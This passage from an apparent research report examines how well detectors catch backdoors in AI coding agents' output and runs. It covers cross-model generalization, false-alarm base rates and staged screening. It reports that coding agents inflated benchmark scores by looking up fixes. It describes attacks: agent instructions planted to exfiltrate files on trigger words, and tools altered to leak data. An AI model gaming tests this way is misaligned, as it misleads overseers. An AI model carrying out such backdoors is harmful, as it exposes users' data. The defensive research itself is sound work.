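But Tan and colleagues also ran seven realistic attacks in a test environment and found that even the best single source of logs revealed fewer than 40% of the expected steps. Combining two well-chosen sources revealed about 1.6 times as many. These findings are consistent with the results on npm, because GuardDog can raise an alarm from one suspicious trace, while an investigator reconstructing the attack needs evidence of every step.

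### How to find out how often traces remain

The collections of known malware all contain only attacks that somebody found, so they may not be representative. Suppose that attackers carry out 100 attacks, and half of them leave local traces. If defenders find 90% of the attacks that leave traces and 10% of those that don't, the collection will contain 45 attacks with traces and five without. Anyone studying it would conclude that 90% of attacks leave traces, when the true figure is 50%.

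A few attackers can also dominate a collection. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on malicious "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, caught 87.9% of 703 skills collected from real use but only 21.6% of the full set of 3,944 malicious skills. Two accounts had published 81% of those 703. The 87.9% rate therefore mostly reflects how well VirusTotal detects a few campaigns, while the 21.6% rate depends on which other attacks the researchers included.

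To measure how often real attacks leave local traces, researchers would need attacks that were discovered without relying on those traces. They could find them through victims' reports of damage, records seized from attackers, or audits of randomly chosen changes. Human auditors would compare the finished program with the company's original requirements and confirm each fault by exploiting it in a sandbox. Researchers would also need complete records of the runs that produced the faulty programs and of harmless runs from the same projects.

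The researchers could then test detectors not tuned to these attacks. Each detector would first receive one layer of evidence, such as the code or the system events, and then several layers together with the specification, always at the same false positive rate, for example 1%. The important comparison would be between the share of attacks caught by at least one single-layer detector and the share caught when the layers are combined. To make this fair, the 1% limit would have to apply to the single-layer detectors as a group, because several separate alarms produce more false alarms than one.

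Evaluations should count independent campaigns, not individual files. If single-layer detectors caught 80 of 100 campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 71% to 87%. If they caught 16 of 20, it would run from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to show whether single-layer detection is good enough. A low rate also wouldn't show whether a better detector could have found traces in the same evidence.

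Audits alone are unlikely to produce enough cases. If one change in 100,000 contained a semantic backdoor, auditors would have to examine 100,000 changes on average to find the first. It would be more practical to start by hiring independent testers to plant backdoors in sandboxed projects, without telling them which detectors will be used. That would measure how often skilled attackers can avoid leaving local traces, though not how often real attackers try to.

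## Do reported detection rates hold in real projects?

Laboratory tests of detectors often use one model, a narrow set of tasks, and about as many attacks as harmless cases. In such a test, Arai's system judged all ten scenarios correctly. A company would use a detector with other models, on projects with their own conventions, and on thousands of changes, very few of which contain a backdoor. Each of these differences can make the detector less useful, even if the published figures are correct.

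### Other models

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether a detector trained on one model's runs works on another's. The 1,198 runs came from agents built on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat V3.1. A quarter of the tasks involved programming, and the rest were web research, data analysis and planning.

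Half the runs contained one of two attacks. In the first, examples planted in the agent's instructions led it to collect files and include their contents in its answer when the request contained words such as "confidential". In the second, altered tools copied what they read to a simulated outside address. Neither attack put a backdoor into finished software, so the study provides evidence only about detectors that monitor runs, not detectors that analyze code.

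Sanna reduced each run to 51 numbers describing the timing and order of its steps, the tools used, and the size of the inputs and outputs. For each of six models, Sanna trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on 160 of that model's runs, then tested it on 40 new runs from each of the six. The detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on the model they were trained on, but only 49.2% on the other models, where guessing would score 50%. The best result on an unfamiliar model was 54.0%.

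A single detector trained on runs from all six models, with the model's name as an extra feature, was right 90.6% of the time. The same kind of detector trained without the name was right 89.8% of the time, a difference of about two runs out of some 240. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on examples of every model. Sanna did not test the detector on a model left out of its training, so the 90.6% is no evidence that it would work on a newly released one.

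Sanna recommends collecting 200 runs per model, half of them with attacks, and retraining every three months or after a major model update. The company must also know which model produced each run. That requirement is harder to apply to a team that mixes models, because every run in the experiment came from a single model. If the designer, coder, reviewer and tester can each use any of three models, there are 81 possible teams, and collecting 200 runs for each would take 16,200 in total. Labelling each step with its model might avoid the need for so many runs, but Sanna did not try it.

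Sanna attributes the gap mainly to timing. Half of the timing features varied widely between models, while none of the features describing the order of steps did. This explanation is plausible, but Sanna did not test it by retraining the detectors without the timing features. Timing also depends on the provider's hardware and network, as Sanna acknowledges, so a detector might fail when the same model moves to another provider.

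The accuracy figures could also mean that the detectors ranked the runs well but had a badly placed alarm threshold, as Fernandez Arias and colleagues' classifier did on unfamiliar tools. A detector that flags every run, or none, also scores 50%. If the threshold is the problem, a company might be able to fix it using only harmless runs from the new model, which are much easier to collect than attacks.

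### Other projects

False positive rates also vary between projects. *MOSAIC-Bench* tested a reviewer based on the model Gemma 4 on 608 ordinary pull requests that eight open-source projects had accepted. The reviewer flagged 28 of them, or 4.6%. It flagged none of the 75 pull requests in two projects, but nine of 75, or 12%, in a third. A company that relied on the average could get more than twice as many false alarms as it expected.

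*From Tokens to Files* (2026) found a larger difference in a separate task, detecting code written with AI. Its researchers set the threshold for flagging a file in advance, then applied it to 19,445 files from before 2022. One version of the detector wrongly flagged 0.55% of all the files but 4.31% of those in the programming language Dart.

Attacks can also be harder to find when they are mixed with ordinary work. In *PRWeaver*, Wang and colleagues placed 16 genuine pull requests among the malicious ones. The detection rate fell by 5–13 percentage points in five combinations of review tool and model, even though the tools still reviewed one pull request at a time.

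### Rare attacks

Suppose that a company makes 10,000 changes, of which five contain a backdoor, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average, it flags 4.5 backdoors and about 500 of the 9,995 harmless changes. Its precision, or share of real alarms, is

precision = 4.5 / (4.5 + 499.75) ≈ 0.9%.

Reviewers would have to examine about 112 alarms for every backdoor they found. A detector that caught all five backdoors would hardly improve this, because its precision would still be only 1%. The false positive rate matters far more:

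| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 18% |
| 0.045% | 4.5 | 50% |
| 0.03% | 3 | 60% |

If 5 of 10,000 code changes contain a backdoor and a detector catches 90% of them, false alarms will outnumber real ones once it flags more than about 0.045% of the harmless changes. Accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 99.95% of the changes correctly.

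The reported false alarm rate on individual changes is 0.2% for Lily and 0.03% for Datadog's system. Datadog reached its rate by tuning the system to its own code for six months, so another company could not expect the same rate when it first starts using the system. Lamb and colleagues say they listed known false alarms in the model's instructions, suppressed alerts about patterns they considered safe, and had security staff check every alert during a trial period of several months.

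The rate of five backdoors in 10,000 changes is also an assumption. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a detector that caught 90% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 0.03% of clean changes would be right in only about 3% of its alarms.

A detector's alarms are less reliable when attacks are rare. In Sanna's results, about 93% of the detector's alarms were real when half the runs contained attacks. Sanna also considers a company with 10,000 runs a day, 100 of which contain an attack. The detector would catch 93 of those attacks but also flag about 703 harmless runs, so only 12% of its alarms would be real.

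A slightly higher detection rate may not justify many more false alarms. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tests AI agents on compiled programs, some with planted backdoors and some clean. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% of the backdoors and flagged no clean programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but wrongly flagged 17% of the clean programs. At that rate, 10,000 clean changes would produce about 1,700 false alarms. The test has only 33 tasks, so GPT-5.2-Codex's true false positive rate could still be several percent. Quesma considers the approach unready for production.

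### Screening in stages

A company can run a cheap detector on every change and send only the flagged ones to a more thorough check. In the example, the second check would receive about 504 changes instead of 10,000. If it flags 90% of the backdoors and 1% of the harmless changes among them, about four backdoors and five false alarms remain, so nearly half of the final alarms are real. However, the two stages together miss 19% of backdoors, while the first alone missed 10%.

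This calculation, like the one for a team of reviewers, assumes that the stages make independent errors. Suppose that 100 of the 500 false alarms concern export functions that have no visible ownership check because their projects check ownership centrally. If the second stage reads the same few lines, it may flag all 100 again. If it does, and also flags 1% of the other 400, 104 false alarms remain and only about 4% of the final alarms are real. Overlap in the backdoors that the stages recognize helps, however. If the second stage confirmed every backdoor that the first had flagged, the company would lose no further detections.

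Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, recommends using one model to find possible vulnerabilities and a different one to validate them. This should help, but giving the second stage different evidence is better still. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes asking an agent for proof that a separate program can check by running the software. In the invoice case, the program could request another customer's invoice and check whether it arrives. A central ownership check would block the request, so the false alarm would be discarded.

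The standard of proof involves a trade-off between false positives and missed vulnerabilities, and Dolan-Gavitt notes that the design of the validation step determines the balance. The first stage must also be sensitive enough not to miss attacks, so Datadog had to make its first stage more sensitive after adding the second. Doutre and colleagues report that the first stage, which had no tools to investigate, had accepted web addresses that merely resembled Datadog's, so they added a fixed list of lookalike addresses to check against.

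### Honest flaws

Harmless cases in laboratory tests can be unrealistically clean. In the tests of distributed backdoors, adding ordinary code to the harmless runs made one detector rank most of them as more suspicious than the attacks. Code from real projects also contains honest mistakes.

In a March 2026 study, DryRun Security had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini build two applications without security instructions. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun found at least one vulnerability in 26 of 30 pull requests (87%). Broken access control, the category that includes the missing ownership check, affected all three agents in both applications. The scans reported 143 issues, but the finished applications contained 53. The agents may have fixed many of the others, or repeated scans may have counted some issues more than once.

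DryRun used its own product to find the vulnerabilities and has a commercial reason to report many. So does Theori, which used its own scanner, Xint, on 28 applications written or rewritten by AI. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that the scans returned 8,827 detections, and that 434 remained after Theori removed duplicates and built exploits to confirm the findings.

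Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports 8,827 alarms. Removing duplicates reduced these to 513, and further checks left 434. The 434 are 5% of the original alarms, but that doesn't measure precision because most of the alarms were duplicates. They are about 85% of the 513, but this is not a reliable precision figure either, because the report first says that Theori proved the 434 exploitable, then describes them in its caveats as "not exploit-proven". It also gives two different accounts of how many findings the checks removed.

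In the small applications Theori examined, the models usually added simple ownership checks correctly, and authorization faults made up 11% of the findings. In the one large application, the share was 28%. Larger projects may therefore contain more accidental faults like the invoice fault, although one application is weak evidence.

Researchers who don't sell scanners have found very different rates. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 tasks in real projects. The most successful agent wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. The tasks were features that human programmers had previously implemented insecurely, so ordinary tasks should produce fewer flaws. In early 2026, Endor Labs, another security vendor, tested newer agents on an extended version of these tasks. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6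 completed 84.4% of them, but only 7.8% securely.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched 8,933 real pull requests from humans and from 2024 and 2025 agents for eight kinds of suspicious pattern. The patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The true share with a flaw could be higher, because a pattern search can't find a missing ownership check, or lower, because some of the matches may be harmless.

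Two other studies show how much results depend on the way vulnerabilities are counted. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 853 findings from the scanner Semgrep in 675 pull requests, without confirming that each is a real vulnerability. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of the agent-written pull requests it examined caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, but that would include any pull request that fixed one flaw and introduced another.

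The rate of honest flaws also depends on the software framework. Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build the same web application in two frameworks and ran 33 fixed exploit tests on the results. Both agents scored 92–96% with FastAPI but 73–75% with Next.js, partly because FastAPI supplies some protections automatically. A company therefore needs to measure the rate in its own projects.

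### Flaw and intent

Even a tool that found every flaw without false alarms would be a poor backdoor detector if it could not distinguish attacks from mistakes. If 2.9% of the 10,000 changes contained an accidental flaw, the tool would flag about 290 of them along with the five backdoors. Fewer than 2% of the flagged changes would contain a backdoor, even though all of them would contain a real flaw.

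Those alarms are still useful. A company should block the XML export until someone adds the ownership check, whatever the reason for the omission. To justify blocking it, a reviewer only has to show that the program lets users do something the specification forbids.

Intent matters when the company decides what else to investigate. If the omission was a mistake, fixing the function and adding a test may be enough. If an attacker caused it, the company also needs to find the malicious request, compromised agent or backdoored model, and check what else came from the same source.

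Proving intent takes much stronger evidence. With five backdoors and 290 honest flaws, the odds that a given flaw is a backdoor are 1 to 58. A clue would have to be 58 times as common among backdoors as among honest flaws just to make the odds even. A missing check isn't that strong a clue, but an instruction telling the coder to leave it out might be. An AI's opinion can be especially weak evidence, since Wang and Mannby's auditor raised false alarms on a clean model.

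Studies that mix up the two goals can be misleading. *MOSAIC-Bench* counts all 28 flagged pull requests as false positives, though some may contain real flaws that the projects overlooked. *MalTotal* (2026), which looks for malicious code in public projects, has the opposite problem. Its reviewers accepted an alarm only if malicious intent was undeniable, and rejected 502 of 1,553 alarms. Most of the rejected alarms were for legitimate tools that behave like malware, such as remote administration programs. Under the same rule, the invoice export would also count as a false alarm, even if an attacker had designed it.

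### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could find out whether laboratory detection rates carry over by combining the difficulties above in one test:

1. **Use whole projects.** The detector would receive the original requirements, the complete code and the records of the agents' work. The researchers would have to remove any later fixes from the project history, because Endor Labs found that coding agents had inflated their benchmark scores by cheating, including by looking up fixes there.
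2. **Include three kinds of changes.** Some would be sound, some would contain honest flaws, and some would contain planted backdoors. All should come from the same projects and include plenty of ordinary code. For each planted backdoor, the test should have an honest flaw of the same type, so that the detector can't succeed merely by recognizing vulnerable code.
3. **Hold out models, attack types and projects.** None of the material used to train or tune the detector should come from the models, attacks or projects in the final test. Some runs should also mix several models.
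4. **Fix the alarm threshold in advance.** The researchers would choose it on other projects, aiming for a false positive rate such as 0.045%, and leave it unchanged. They would then report the detection rate and the actual false positive rate for every model and project.
5. **Score flaws and intent separately.** An alarm about an honest flaw would be correct when the question is whether to block the change, but false when the question is whether someone planted a backdoor.

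To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.045%, the test would need about 6,700 harmless changes, even if the detector raised no false alarms. If the true rate were 0.045%, the chance of no false alarms on n independent changes would be (1 − 0.00045)^n, which falls below 5% when n is about 6,700. Even the 432 harmless changes used to test Lily are far too few.

Laboratory detection rates would hold in real projects if they stayed about the same on unfamiliar models, attacks and projects, with the false positive rate still near its target. They would not hold if detection fell sharply, or if false alarms rose tenfold at the same threshold. If the detector found most flaws but ranked backdoors no higher than honest mistakes, a company could use it to block dangerous changes but not to identify attackers.

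Kokkonis and colleagues' evaluation of Lily comes closest to this design because it used real projects, included safe changes and reported low false positive rates. However, Lily flags unusual combinations of system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. Exporting another customer's invoice can use exactly the same calls as exporting one's own, so Lily's 90% detection rate can't be used to estimate how often it would catch a backdoor like the one in the invoice program.
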